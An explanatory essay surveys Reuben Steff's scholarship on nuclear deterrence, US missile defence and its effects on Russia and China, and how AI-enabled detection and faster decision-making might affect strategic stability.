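# Reuben Steff on AI, deterrence, strategic stability and the military balance

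## Reuben Steff's work and the deterrence theory behind it

Reuben Steff is a scholar of international relations who writes on nuclear deterrence, missile defence, artificial intelligence (AI) and the rivalry between the United States and China. He is now an assistant professor at Mendel University in Brno, in the Czech Republic, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' profile *Dr Reuben Steff*, but he spent most of his career in New Zealand. In Line of Defence's *Academic Spotlight*, an interview from around the end of 2020, he said he had spent nine years at the University of Otago, finishing with a doctorate on nuclear deterrence and great-power competition. He then worked in New Zealand's foreign ministry for two and a half years. According to Georgetown University's page *Dr. Reuben Steff*, he started in the ministry's International Security and Disarmament Division,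 where he handled counter-terrorism and transnational crime, and then moved to the Strategic Policy Division. He later taught at the University of Waikato.

Steff's earliest publications are about missile defence. In his doctoral thesis, *Deterrence, Global Security and the Long Road to the Deployment* (2012), he examined why the idea of shooting down incoming missiles had become so influential in American strategy. The thesis became a book, *Strategic Thinking, Deterrence and the US Ballistic Missile Defense Project* (2013, though some lists give 2014). He and Nicholas Khoo then wrote an article, *This program will not be a threat to them* (2014), and a book, *Security at a Price* (2017), both on how American missile defence affected relations with Russia and China.

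Steff turned to AI in 2018, when he spent a week doing research in Washington and wrote it up in a long blog post, *Emerging Technologies* (2018), which he described as only scratching the surface. He published two scholarly works in 2020: a book chapter on nuclear deterrence and disruptive technologies, and *Emerging Technologies and International Security*, a volume edited with Joe Burton and Simona Soare that carries a 2021 copyright date. Steff wrote that volume's chapter on AI and small states, and co-wrote its chapter on AI and the US-China military balance with Khusrow Abbasi. His newer work, including a 2025 book, is mostly about New Zealand's place between the United States and China. His main texts on AI therefore predate the wide use of large language models, and the deterrence theory behind them is much older.

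Steff draws on established deterrence theory. Raymond Omara, a US Air Force colonel who reviewed Steff's 2013 book for Strategic Studies Quarterly, found the opening chapter useful as a short primer on deterrence and on realism (the school that explains states' behavior by power and insecurity), but thought it added nothing to the existing literature. Most of the concepts go back to a 1950s argument about whether owning nuclear weapons is enough to prevent a nuclear war.

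### From retaliation to mutual vulnerability

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the attacker that its losses would be too great or that the attack would fail. With nuclear weapons, the obvious way to do this is to threaten to retaliate by destroying the attacker's cities if it destroys yours. Many people in the 1950s thought this threat would deter attacks more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere argued that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads, with a missile for each, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, a Soviet attack would still be madness, because ten hydrogen bombs are terrible enough.

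Albert Wohlstetter was an analyst at RAND, the research organisation that did much of the US Air Force's strategic thinking. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), he objected that Rovere's example assumed the ten bombs would arrive, when ten thousand warheads would fall on the bombers first. Even if the aircraft were spread over ten sites, in shelters strong enough to survive at the edge of a bomb crater, Wohlstetter put the chance of any one of them surviving at about one in a million. He wrote that to deter an attack "means being able to strike back in spite of it."

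A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. It depends heavily on survivability, the likelihood that a state's nuclear weapons escape destruction in a first strike. The number of weapons a state has is a poor guide to either. Many people at the time believed, for instance, that a third of America's strategic bombers were in the air and ready for combat at any moment, and so safe from an attack on their bases. Wohlstetter checked the flying hours and found that the bombers averaged 31 hours aloft in a month of 732, about four percent, even counting aircraft with no bombs on board.

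Nor is surviving the attack sufficient. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. operate stably in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms;
2. survive the enemy's attack;
3. make the decision to retaliate and communicate it to the forces;
4. reach enemy territory with enough fuel to complete the mission;
5. penetrate active defences, which then meant fighters and surface-to-air missiles;
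6. destroy the target in spite of shelters, dispersal or evacuation.

A weapon must clear all five wartime hurdles, so the risks of failure compound. If it had a 90% chance of clearing each one, and the chances were independent, it would do its job only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). An attacker can also choose which hurdle to raise. Bombing the bases raises the second, cutting communications raises the third, and missile defence raises the fifth, so a state can lose confidence in its deterrent without losing any weapons.

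The list also explains why counterforce matters. Counterforce attacks target an enemy's weapons and command systems, such as a Soviet missile strike on American bomber bases, while countervalue attacks target cities. *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a set of notes hosted by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, compares two quantities. D1 is the damage the United States could do to the Soviet Union in an all-out countervalue attack if it struck first, and D2 is the damage it could do after absorbing an all-out Soviet counterforce strike. D2 is presumably always smaller, because the strike would destroy some American weapons, and the difference is the damage the Soviet Union would avoid by striking first. If D2 is still intolerable, that reduction gives the Soviet Union no reason to strike first. The same reasoning applies with the countries reversed. By the notes'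 rough dating, both countries could do intolerable damage after absorbing a first strike only from 1968, following an American monopoly (1945–1952), a "delicate balance" (1953–1961) and American superiority (1962–1967).

Once both pass, each can destroy the other and neither can prevent it. This is mutual vulnerability, better known in the form of mutually assured destruction. The central claim of deterrence theory is that this vulnerability restrains both sides. A government that cannot escape retaliation has no reason to start a nuclear war, and some reason to avoid anything that might grow into one. According to a classic statement of this view, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) quotes to criticise it, such powers will not deliberately fight a major conventional war, and even border skirmishes between them become less likely.

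The last part of that claim looks too strong. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western states armed Ukraine, and each side did the other serious damage without using nuclear weapons. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a 2026 roundtable on emerging technologies in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests reading this as a case of the stability–instability paradox, in which both sides feel freer to fight below the nuclear level because they trust the nuclear stalemate to hold. Mutual vulnerability may well restrain the use of nuclear weapons without restraining much other conflict.

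Strategists have also long disagreed about whether a state should accept vulnerability. In the abstract of his thesis, Steff divides American strategists into an Arms Control School, who believed security required accepting mutual destruction with the Soviet Union, and the Nuclear Warfighters, who thought it morally and strategically necessary to build defences. The Arms Control School seemed to have won by 1972, when the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted both sides' missile defences.

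Analysts still disagree about mutual vulnerability. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues that it stops working with three nuclear peers, because any two could combine against the third and achieve first-strike superiority. But extra warheads help an attacker only if it can find the targets, so two arsenals are little better than one against submarines that neither partner can locate. By contrast, Perkovich's *Engaging China* treats vulnerability between the United States and China as a fact with "no technological escape" and as the necessary starting point for any serious diplomacy between them.

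### Punishment and denial

The discussion so far has covered deterrence by punishment, in which the attacker may get what it wants but suffers too much harm for the attack to be worthwhile. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that it will not get what it wants. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a car. If there are cameras nearby and nothing valuable on the seat, the thief moves on to an easier target.

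Military forces can deter by punishment or by denial, and it is not always obvious which they are meant to do. A small garrison on an ally's border cannot stop an invasion, but an attack on it is meant to trigger retaliation. Strategists call this a tripwire, and it deters by punishment. A garrison strong enough to defeat the invasion deters by denial. The American Interest's *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (2015) argues that this leaves less room for misunderstanding, since only contact with the invader activates the force. RAND's *Deterring Russia and Iran* similarly distinguishes the ability to reinforce a region quickly, which signals denial, from stationing extra strike forces there, which signals punishment.

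Between nuclear rivals, deterrence by denial can conflict with deterrence by punishment. A missile shield serves its owner as denial, but it also weakens the rival's threat of punishment, which the rival may have been relying on for its own safety.

### Two kinds of stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear rival has an incentive to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to race for new arms (arms-race stability). This definition is credited to Edward Warner, who represented the US Defense Department in the New START arms control talks. In New Paradigms Forum's *Restoring Strategic Stability in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, Christopher Ford, a former US official, calls it the most common definition among nuclear specialists. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a comparison of national usages, calls it one of the narrowest. It may be both, since it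 leaves out conventional war, alliances and politics, which makes it easier to use.

Crisis stability fails when waiting becomes dangerous. If two states in a confrontation each doubt that their forces would survive an attack, each has a reason to fire early. Each also knows that the other has the same reason, which makes waiting seem even more dangerous, so fear grows on both sides even if neither government wanted a war. States that feel exposed in this way may adopt launch on warning, a policy of firing when sensors report an attack and before the missiles land, or may let field commanders fire without asking the capital. These steps protect the ability to retaliate but make a mistake more dangerous.

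The mistakes can be mundane. Scott Sagan recounts in *The Limits of Safety* that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, a bear intruding on a military base near Duluth, Minnesota, set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm for the start of a war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. Had they flown, the episode could have become a case of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more severe although no side intends it to.

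Arms-race stability breaks down more slowly, as a state decides that its arsenal is no longer enough and builds more, and its rival responds in the same way. The Russian analyst Alexey Arbatov argues in *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019) that deterrence produces this result by itself unless negotiated limits restrain it. The two kinds of stability can also conflict. A large fleet of well-hidden submarines improves crisis stability because it gives a state less reason to fire early, but building the fleet may still provoke a rival into a programme of its own. Making forces more survivable can also make them less safe. Wohlstetter warned that keeping many more armed bombers in the air would increase the risk of accidents.

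Governments do not always want stability. Thomas Schelling, the economist who did most to define the idea, was at the same time developing ways to use nuclear weapons for coercion. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Francis Gavin points to a memo on nuclear strategy that Schelling sent President Kennedy during the Berlin crisis. In Gavin's view, the United States never truly accepted that an enemy's nuclear weapons should deter it. If he is right, at least one major power has repeatedly tried to escape the condition the theory describes.

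### Why precautions alarm others

States usually describe new weapons as defensive, and often they mean it. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and provoke a response. Suppose a country buys more bombers so that enough of them will survive a surprise attack. It could also use them to launch one, and a cautious neighbour that can't be sure of the country's intention will plan for the worse possibility. Steff's writing on missile defence relies on this concept more than any other.

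The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence–defence balance, which is how easy and cheap it is to attack compared with defending. In Wohlstetter's example, spreading bombers over more air bases makes them harder to destroy, but the defender has to build, maintain and operate each new base, while the attacker only has to deliver one more weapon, which costs much less. Past a certain point, the defender loses financially with each base it adds.

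Glenn Kent, then a brigadier general in the US Air Force, reached the same result on a national scale. According to his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*, he spent most of a year comparing every means of limiting the damage from a Soviet nuclear attack, including offensive weapons, air and missile defences, warning systems and fallout shelters. He found that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any of these efforts by enlarging its attack, and for less than the United States had spent on them. American policy then shifted its emphasis from limiting damage to securing a second strike. On this account, mutual vulnerability resulted as much from relative costs as from doctrine, and those costs depend on the price and capabilities of the weapons available at the time.

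Steff's later work uses the terms narrow AI and autonomy, which mean different things. Narrow AI, which he calls "weak" AI in Asia Media Centre's *Winner of AI race will determine leader of 21st century* (2018), is software that performs a particular task, such as playing chess or trading shares, sometimes better than people can. Autonomy in weapons is the degree to which a system can select and attack targets without a human decision. A program that picks out missile launchers in satellite photographs for an analyst is narrow AI with no authority to fire, while a landmine goes off without anyone's decision and contains no AI.

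## Missile defence and how a defensive weapon can weaken deterrence

Ballistic missile defence systems detect incoming ballistic missiles and try to destroy them before they land. Steff concluded in the thesis that the first American deployment had been "rather destabilising", even though an interceptor threatens no city and can only hit something that another state has already launched. In his account, the United States created a new security dilemma with Russia and China, and gained only modest security against the "rogue states", chiefly North Korea and Iran, whose missiles it wanted to stop.

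### How a thin shield can threaten a large arsenal

Russia can launch far more warheads at the United States than the few dozen American long-range interceptors could stop. But Russian planners worry that the United States could attack first and destroy most of Russia's missiles on the ground. The interceptors would then face only the few missiles that survived and that Russia still managed to launch, and they might be able to stop those. A first strike and missile defence raise two of Wohlstetter's hurdles at once, so Russia has to judge them together.

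The Russian general staff seems to regard "left-of-launch", the American concept of disabling missiles before they take off, as an essential part of the American missile defence effort. Dmitry Stefanovich discusses the concept in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Indispensable Link*. The general staff translates it as "prestart intercept", and to many Russian planners it looks like a renamed form of counterforce.

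Steff's *Game changer competition* (2016) also connects missile defence to a first strike. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, American analysts were debating whether it wanted nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy another country's arsenal in a first strike and so escape mutual vulnerability. National missile defence would, in theory, complement such a strike. Steff does not show that Washington had adopted this plan, but the argument requires only that a cautious planner in Moscow or Beijing can't rule it out.

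Planners also have to consider how a limited missile defence might expand. Sankaran (2025), in *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*, describes "technology creep", in which American engineers keep improving the parts of a larger defence while American doctrine promises a limited one. For example, a new naval radar, the SPY-6, is almost 100 times more sensitive than the one it replaces. When Russian officials first worried that the Navy's SM-3 interceptors might hit intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), American officials ridiculed the idea, according to Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official whom Sankaran quotes. The Pentagon later scheduled a test of the interceptor against an ICBM target, and the test succeeded in November 2020.

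The United States reacted in much the same way when the Soviet Union was building defences. Sankaran recounts that in the 1960s the Pentagon planned against a "greater than expected" threat, a Soviet shield better than the highest American intelligence estimates. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara said in 1967 that the evidence made little difference, because planners had to assume a limited system could grow into a capable one. The United States put several independently aimed warheads on each missile, partly to stay ahead of defences the Soviets had not built. By the late 1960s it could destroy half the Soviet population and 80% of Soviet industry, although the Pentagon had judged 20% and 50% enough for deterrence. This is probably the best evidence for the mechanism, because it comes from the country that now tells others not to worry about its missile defences.

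Fears about missile defence can still exaggerate what it can do. The National Academies' *Regional Ballistic Missile Defense in the Context of Strategic Stability* (2021) found that current and planned American regional defences could not prevent a major Russian attack or counterstrike, and noted that Russian officials had said the same. That finding covers regional systems, such as those in Europe, and does not settle what a larger system might do after a successful first strike. Deep Cuts' *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* holds that missile defence remains ineffective against the major powers' arsenals but is still destabilising over the long term.

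### Why the United States built it

Steff attributes the American decision mostly to domestic causes. The ABM Treaty banned national defences against ICBMs but permitted theatre defences, which protect troops and allies from shorter-range missiles. The Nuclear Warfighters kept arguing for national defences as well.

The older view began to give way during Bill Clinton's presidency, which was arguably the turning point. Steff titled the book's chapter on it "Holding the Line Against the Nuclear Warfighters?" The question mark seems deserved, because Clinton kept the treaty but in 1999 signed a law making it national policy to deploy a limited national defence as soon as the technology allowed. Steff says the idea eventually gained legitimacy in the late 1990s, before George W. Bush took office.

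Bush announced the withdrawal from the treaty in December 2001. According to Steff, the administration argued that threats of retaliation were unreliable against rogue states and China. In 2004 it began installing the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, a system of long-range interceptors in Alaska and California that try to hit warheads as they coast through space. In his 2002 directive on the programme, Bush said there would be no final, fixed design. That made sense for an immature technology, but it also meant no one could tell Russia or China where the programme would stop.

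Barack Obama changed the missile defence hardware more than the policy, and Khoo and Steff saw "a striking continuity" with Bush. Obama cancelled Bush's planned third site in Poland and the Czech Republic and replaced it with the European Phased Adaptive Approach, which deployed other defences across Europe in stages. His administration also sold missile defence systems to allies in the Middle East and north-east Asia. The New START treaty Obama signed with Russia in 2010 acknowledged the link between offensive and defensive arms, but he refused to accept limits on missile defence.

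Steff explains this history using neoclassical realism. Neorealism, the simpler version of realism, explains what states do by the distribution of power among them. Neoclassical realism also considers domestic politics, interest groups and the ideas of influential people, on the grounds that a state can pursue its national interest in more than one way. Steff thinks these domestic factors matter most when one state dominates the system. A dominant state expects fewer drawbacks and risks from new policies, which makes it easier for determined people to push narrow goals that are bad for the country.

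This fits the timing fairly well. The United States deployed a national missile defence when its main nuclear rival was at its weakest, which is hard to explain by outside threats alone. But some combination of power, politics and ideas can explain almost any decision, so the method is persuasive only where the historical detail shows which of them drove the decision. In the thesis, Steff attributed deployment to factors within the American state "rather than objective external realities". By 2016, after talking to researchers in Washington, he thought domestic interests still played a role but that each side now believed it faced an external threat. Both views could be right if a project with largely domestic origins helped create the rivalry that later justified it.

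### What Russia and China did in response

Many scholars in the 2000s thought no state was seriously balancing against American power. Balancing means acting to offset a stronger state, either by building up one's own forces (internal) or by finding allies (external). Others saw only "soft" balancing, such as diplomatic obstruction. Steff and Khoo argued that missile defence had produced hard internal balancing, meaning that Russia and China built weapons and changed doctrine to counter it. *Security at a Price* (Khoo and Steff, 2017) extended the argument to Iran and North Korea and concluded that American missile defence had eroded the security of the United States and its allies. The book switches to neorealism, which is reasonable because its subject is how other states reacted to missile defence, not why the United States built it.

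Steff gives the most specific list of countermeasures in the 2016 article. The dates in the table are his.

| Country | Weapon | Status according to Steff | Relevant feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Topol-M, a land-based ICBM | deployed in 2010 | a re-entry vehicle (the casing around the warhead) that manoeuvres to evade interceptors |
| Russia | Bulava, a submarine-launched missile | in service from June 2012 | described as a submarine version of the Topol-M |
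| Russia | Sarmat, a "super heavy" ICBM | due in 2016 | reported as able to penetrate American defences |
| China | DF-31A, an ICBM | being deployed | moves by road |
| China | DF-41, an ICBM | seventh successful test in 2016 | could carry up to ten warheads |

Two of the Russian dates need correcting. Russia put its first Topol-Ms on duty in the late 1990s, while the ABM Treaty was still in force. The missile that entered service around 2010 was the Yars, a related design that carries several warheads. The Topol-M therefore can't have begun as a response to Bush's withdrawal from the treaty, though its designers may well have had Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s in mind. The Sarmat did not make its first full test flight until 2022.

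The features in the last column also serve different purposes, so only some of them are good evidence for Steff's claim. A manoeuvring re-entry vehicle helps a warhead get past interceptors and is of little use without them. Road-mobile launchers help missiles survive a first strike, and China would want them even if the United States had no missile defence. Multiple warheads can overwhelm missile defences, but they also let a state hit more targets with the same number of missiles.

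Steff also points to a Chinese ballistic missile submarine force, signs of change in China's policy of not using nuclear weapons first, and a Chinese interceptor programme. China's interest in interceptors has risen and fallen with America's since the early 1960s, which suggests to Steff a pattern of action and reaction. Interceptors can also destroy satellites, as China showed in 2007, and Steff quotes a Chinese officer who said that space was the more important application. The Atlantic Council notes that discussions of American missile defence often omit the Russian and Chinese programmes. Those programmes make it harder to take Moscow's and Beijing's objections entirely at face value, although a state may take part in a competition it dislikes to avoid falling behind.

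Better evidence about Russia's response to missile defence appeared after both of Steff's books. In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons that Cimbala and Lowther, in *Putin and Missile Defense Malaise*, describe as intended to get around American defences. They included a long-range torpedo with a nuclear warhead, a hypersonic glider and a cruise missile able to reach other continents. Putin said that missile defences would be useless against weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. A torpedo is a slow way to attack a city across an ocean, and it is hard to see why Russia would pay for one unless it worried that American defences could stop its ballistic missiles.

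### The proposal to build defences together

In 2013 Steff proposed cooperative missile defence among the United States, China and Russia. The reasoning follows from his other work. If rivals fear a shield because they can't be sure whom it is meant to stop, building or operating part of it jointly might let all three defend against small arsenals without suspecting one another of preparing a first strike.

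*Global Missile Defense Cooperation and China*, an abstract from CISAC, Stanford's security studies centre, argues that a closed missile defence partnership between Washington and Moscow would stabilise their relationship at China's expense. It recommends opening the partnership to others and starting with low-cost measures, such as shared early warning and advance notice of launches. The Carnegie Moscow Center (2013) thought Beijing might accept some cooperation if it had guarantees that the American and Russian systems were not directed at China.

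Even two-way cooperation on missile defence was failing by then. According to The Simons Foundation's *Disarming Arctic Security*, NATO invited Russia to take part in missile defence in 2010, and the Kremlin set up a working group in 2011 and appointed an envoy in 2012, but abolished both in late 2013. The Nuclear Threat Initiative describes the distrust behind this. Moscow suspected that Washington wanted its approval for unlimited defences, and Washington suspected that Moscow only wanted to derail the programme. Such cooperation is supposed to build trust, but it requires states to share sensitive data before they trust each other.

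By 2016 Steff was recommending smaller steps, such as a ban on testing hypersonic missiles or anti-satellite weapons, with New Zealand as one of the sponsors. An American government insider had told him to expect no major arms control treaty for ten years. Small Wars Journal's *Missile Defense, The Future of Arms Control, and the Three-Body Problem* (2026), written after New START expired, returns to the larger idea. It proposes that the three powers allow limited ground-based defences to grow only as offensive forces shrink, and share information through joint data centres.

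### Would they have modernised anyway?

Omara, in a review of the 2013 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, thought Steff had failed to prove its central claim. Russia's economy and conventional forces collapsed after the Soviet Union did, so nuclear weapons became more important to its standing as a great power. Omara thought Russia would have rebuilt them whatever the United States did about missile defence. He argued that China's military modernisation began as a reaction to the 1991 Gulf War, when American forces showed how fast and precise conventional warfare had become. He also objected that much of the book's evidence on Russian and Chinese thinking came from news aggregation websites.

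The point about sources is the most damaging. The evidence needed to show that missile defence caused a weapons programme would be records of why officials approved it. Public statements are a poor substitute because governments like to blame their rivals for their own spending, and Putin had good reason to present the 2018 weapons as a forced response to missile defence. But Omara's alternative causes explain less than he suggests. Russia's weakness explains why it kept and replaced its nuclear missiles, but not why it wanted warheads that evade interceptors. The Gulf War is a good explanation for China's precision weapons but a weaker one for its long-range nuclear missiles.

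Steff's article contains some of the best evidence for Omara's side. It reports that every nuclear power was modernising its arsenal, including India and Pakistan, and that the United States planned to spend $350 billion on its own arsenal between 2015 and 2024. Missiles and submarines wear out, and most of these countries were not trying to defeat American missile defences. *Theories of Non-Balancing and Russia's Foreign Policy* (2017) also describes Russia as hard balancing, but presents this as a response to American hegemony in general. Russia could have been balancing against NATO's expansion and American conventional power as well as missile defence, and a new missile would be useful against all three.

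Supporters of missile defence make a broader objection. The Heritage Foundation (2024) denies that defences contribute meaningfully to instability with Russia and China, and wants a system able to defeat at least a significant salvo from either. Ellis (2025), in *Re-examining National Missile Defense Strategy*, bases the case for missile defence on deterrence by denial. Even a shield that cannot stop every missile can make a small strike unreliable, so an adversary could no longer confidently threaten one, for example to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. Ellis argues that American restraint has achieved nothing, since China has expanded its arsenal quickly while American homeland defences stayed modest, and that this mismatch suggests China has motives other than fear of the shield.

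The denial argument has some force against limited threats. *The Shield and the Sword* (2025) notes that the large-scale use of missile defence in Israel and Ukraine has shown both its strengths and its limits, and has renewed interest in buying it. But those defences faced conventional missiles, and stopping most of a conventional attack saves most of the targets. A nuclear attacker who needs only a few warheads to get through can respond to a partial shield by firing more. Ellis accepts that ground-based interceptors cannot keep up with the Russian and Chinese arsenals even if the United States builds many more, so he wants to move beyond such interceptors. President Trump had already ordered a homeland shield against attacks from major powers as well as rogue states, now called Golden Dome, in January 2025, four months before Ellis's paper appeared.

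Ellis's inference from the mismatch is weaker than it looks. An excessive build-up can still be a reaction to missile defence. The American build-up of the 1960s was far out of proportion to the Soviet defences that provoked it, because planners were preparing for defences that did not exist yet. The timing is harder for Steff to explain. The United States began installing ground-based interceptors in 2004, but in 2016 Steff still described China as expanding "slowly but surely", with about 250 warheads, some 50 of them able to reach the United States. A limited defence threatened an arsenal that small more than it threatened Russia's, so if missile defence were the main cause of China's build-up, China should have sped up sooner.

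The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in Steff's books. Missile defence very probably influenced what kinds of weapons Russia built, since some of them have little purpose other than getting past it. It also gave China a reason to want more warheads and more ways to deliver them. Steff does not show how much smaller either arsenal would have been without missile defence.

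## AI and nuclear deterrence

Steff extended the argument from missile defence to AI in a 2020 chapter, *Nuclear Deterrence in a New Age of Disruptive Technologies and Great Power Competition*. In its abstract, he describes a "second nuclear age" in which established nuclear powers compete, rogue states and terrorist groups seek nuclear weapons, and a technological arms race breaks out. He argues that missile defences, cyber tools, AI and social media are undermining deterrence and strategic stability. He concludes that rivalry among the United States, China and Russia leaves little room for disarmament, so arms control must be redesigned around the most destabilising features of this environment.

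The items on his list do different kinds of damage. Missile defence stops weapons in flight, and a cyberattack might stop the order to launch them. AI could help with both, and with finding weapons before they launch. Social media would instead most likely affect judgement in a crisis, when a false report of an attack could spread faster than officials can check it.

Steff's May 2018 blog post explains in more detail how AI might do this. He imagined a state combining image recognition with hacked and stolen data to map a rival's satellites, or trying to track every American submarine. He also compared autonomous weapons to trading algorithms that had helped cause sudden market falls, and warned that outsiders could feed false data to the systems a government relies on. These remarks suggest two mechanisms, one involving finding weapons and the other involving speed.

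### How better detection makes hidden forces vulnerable

Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive a first strike mainly because the attacker doesn't know where they are. The attacker may already have much of the data it needs to find them. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, discussed this in a 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. Winter-Levy said the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Machine learning could work through the backlog. China parades its mobile launchers through Beijing, so photographs for training the software are easy to find.

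The software picks out likely launchers and narrows the area where each could be, but the attacker still has to strike before the launcher leaves that area. Suppose a launcher can drive at 60 km/h and a missile arrives 30 minutes after the last sighting. The launcher could be anywhere within 30 km of that spot, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. Halving the delay cuts the area to about 700 square kilometres. In most unclassified models, according to Winter-Levy, the attacker bombards the whole area with nuclear warheads. A smaller area needs fewer warheads, and if the areas shrink far enough, the attacker has enough warheads for every launcher.

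At sea, an attacker could search for submarines by placing sensors in narrow passages, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and using AI to combine sonar with other faint signals. Steel hulls disturb the local magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a wake that radar satellites can detect.

Nuclear forces can still be hard to find, especially underwater. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies depend on low-frequency sound, which the ocean distorts and shipping noise drowns out. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Underwater drones could follow them, but most have little endurance and can't communicate far without revealing their position. On land, the defender can cover roads with netting, build decoys and move launchers at night or under cloud. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for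 Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may improve deception more than detection, which would make AI a "fog of war machine".

But the advantage can shift for a while. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the open ocean. Even then, it never came close to finding all of them at once. A study by Steve Fetter and Jay Sankaran, as summarised by CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, similarly concludes that radar satellites and machine learning could in theory track mobile missiles but are unlikely to give one side a lasting advantage. On this evidence mobile launchers look more exposed than submarines, so AI tracking is a bigger worry for Russia and China than for Britain, whose nuclear weapons are all at sea.

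Steff's post also claimed that a nuclear power with a fully operational quantum computer could instantly locate every enemy submarine, missile, silo and bomber. This is wrong, or at least confuses quantum computers with quantum sensors. A quantum computer does certain calculations much faster than an ordinary one, but it doesn't detect anything. *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?* (Kroenig, 2021) lists its potential military uses as secure communications and code-breaking. Breaking an enemy's codes might reveal patrol orders, but it wouldn't reveal the position of a submarine that sends no messages if nobody else has recorded where it is. Quantum sensors, which measure very small physical changes, are a more plausible threat to submarines, but they would still have to search a vast ocean.

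### Why the last few weapons matter

Detection and missile defence reinforce each other, as some simple arithmetic shows. The example is an illustration, not Steff's. Let N be the number of warheads a state has, f the share an attacker destroys first, and d the share of the survivors that missile defences intercept:

Weapons arriving = N(1 − f)(1 − d)

With 100 warheads and defences that stop half of what reaches them (d = 0.5), the results are:

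| Share destroyed first (f) | Warheads surviving | Warheads arriving |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 1 |

Raising f from 0.90 to 0.98 cuts the retaliation by four-fifths. To get back to five arriving warheads by building more, the defender would need 500 instead of 100, assuming the attacker found the new ones just as easily. It could also get there by hiding its existing warheads well enough to bring f back down to 0.90. A state that can hide its forces can therefore respond cheaply to better detection, while one that can't has a reason to build many more weapons.

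The attacker also can't be sure which row of the table will apply. If it expects to destroy 98% of the warheads but decoys fool its sensors and it destroys only half, 25 arrive. Its errors would probably cluster, since a decoy that fools the software in one place is likely to fool it elsewhere. Even if the strike goes to plan, two warheads survive, and if defenses have an independent 50% chance of stopping each, there is a 75% chance that at least one gets through. An undetected submarine makes the strike riskier. If it carries a quarter of the 100 warheads, f can't exceed 0.75, and 12 or 13 arrive. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200.

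No one can rehearse such an attack either. Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were, let alone start a nuclear war based on that claim.

Strategists disagree about how much it matters to be able to destroy most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear arsenal. In the view that Winter-Levy associates with mutually assured destruction, destroying 90% matters little because the remaining 10% would still devastate the attacker. Proponents of damage limitation, which has long shaped American policy, see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Partial success in tracking a rival's nuclear forces might therefore encourage them to take more risks, even if it didn't sway strategists who hold the first view. The rival has to plan for the proponents of damage limitation because it can't know who will be advising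 the president in a crisis.

### How speed shortens human judgement

AI can also make nuclear war more likely without finding a single nuclear weapon. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, warns that military AI outside nuclear systems may shorten the time for decisions and bias leaders towards acting. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out most of the steps by which this could happen:

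1. Militaries adopt AI so that they can plan and strike faster than an opponent in a conventional war.
2. The opponent fears losing the war, or its own leaders, before it has time to make a reasoned decision.
3. It therefore adopts launch on warning or delegates the authority to fire.
4. A warning of attack appears, and officials have only minutes to judge it.
5. They act on a false alarm, and the other side retaliates.

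This would be inadvertent escalation, and the fourth step has already happened without AI. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned and told his superiors.

A future officer might trust the machine more because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement over one's own. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people monitored events with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to flag and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

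This problem is especially serious in early warning. Developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks, because there is no large set of real ones. Steff's point about false data also applies, since an enemy wouldn't need to break into the launch system if it could change the data going into the warning system.

Steff also uses a comparison with financial markets to show the danger of two automated systems reacting to each other. A trading algorithm can help cause a crash by maximising profit as its designers intended, and competition discourages firms from restraining it. A new algorithm's behaviour among the others is also hard to predict. Two militaries' systems might likewise respond correctly to each other and still start a battle that neither commander ordered. The military problem is worse in one respect, because a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too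 fast, but no one has the authority to halt two armies.

Deterrence requires reassurance as well as threats, because an adversary has to believe that it will not be punished if it holds back. Lonergan notes that fast, autonomous forces may make a threat more credible but undermine this reassurance if nobody can call them off in time.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, and officials need 10 minutes to confirm the launch and 5 to send an order, leaders have 15 minutes to decide. Software that confirmed the launch in 2 minutes would give them 23. NTI (2025) also lists greater confidence in warnings as an opportunity AI offers. But leaders gain this time only if their government doesn't use the extra minutes to respond faster.

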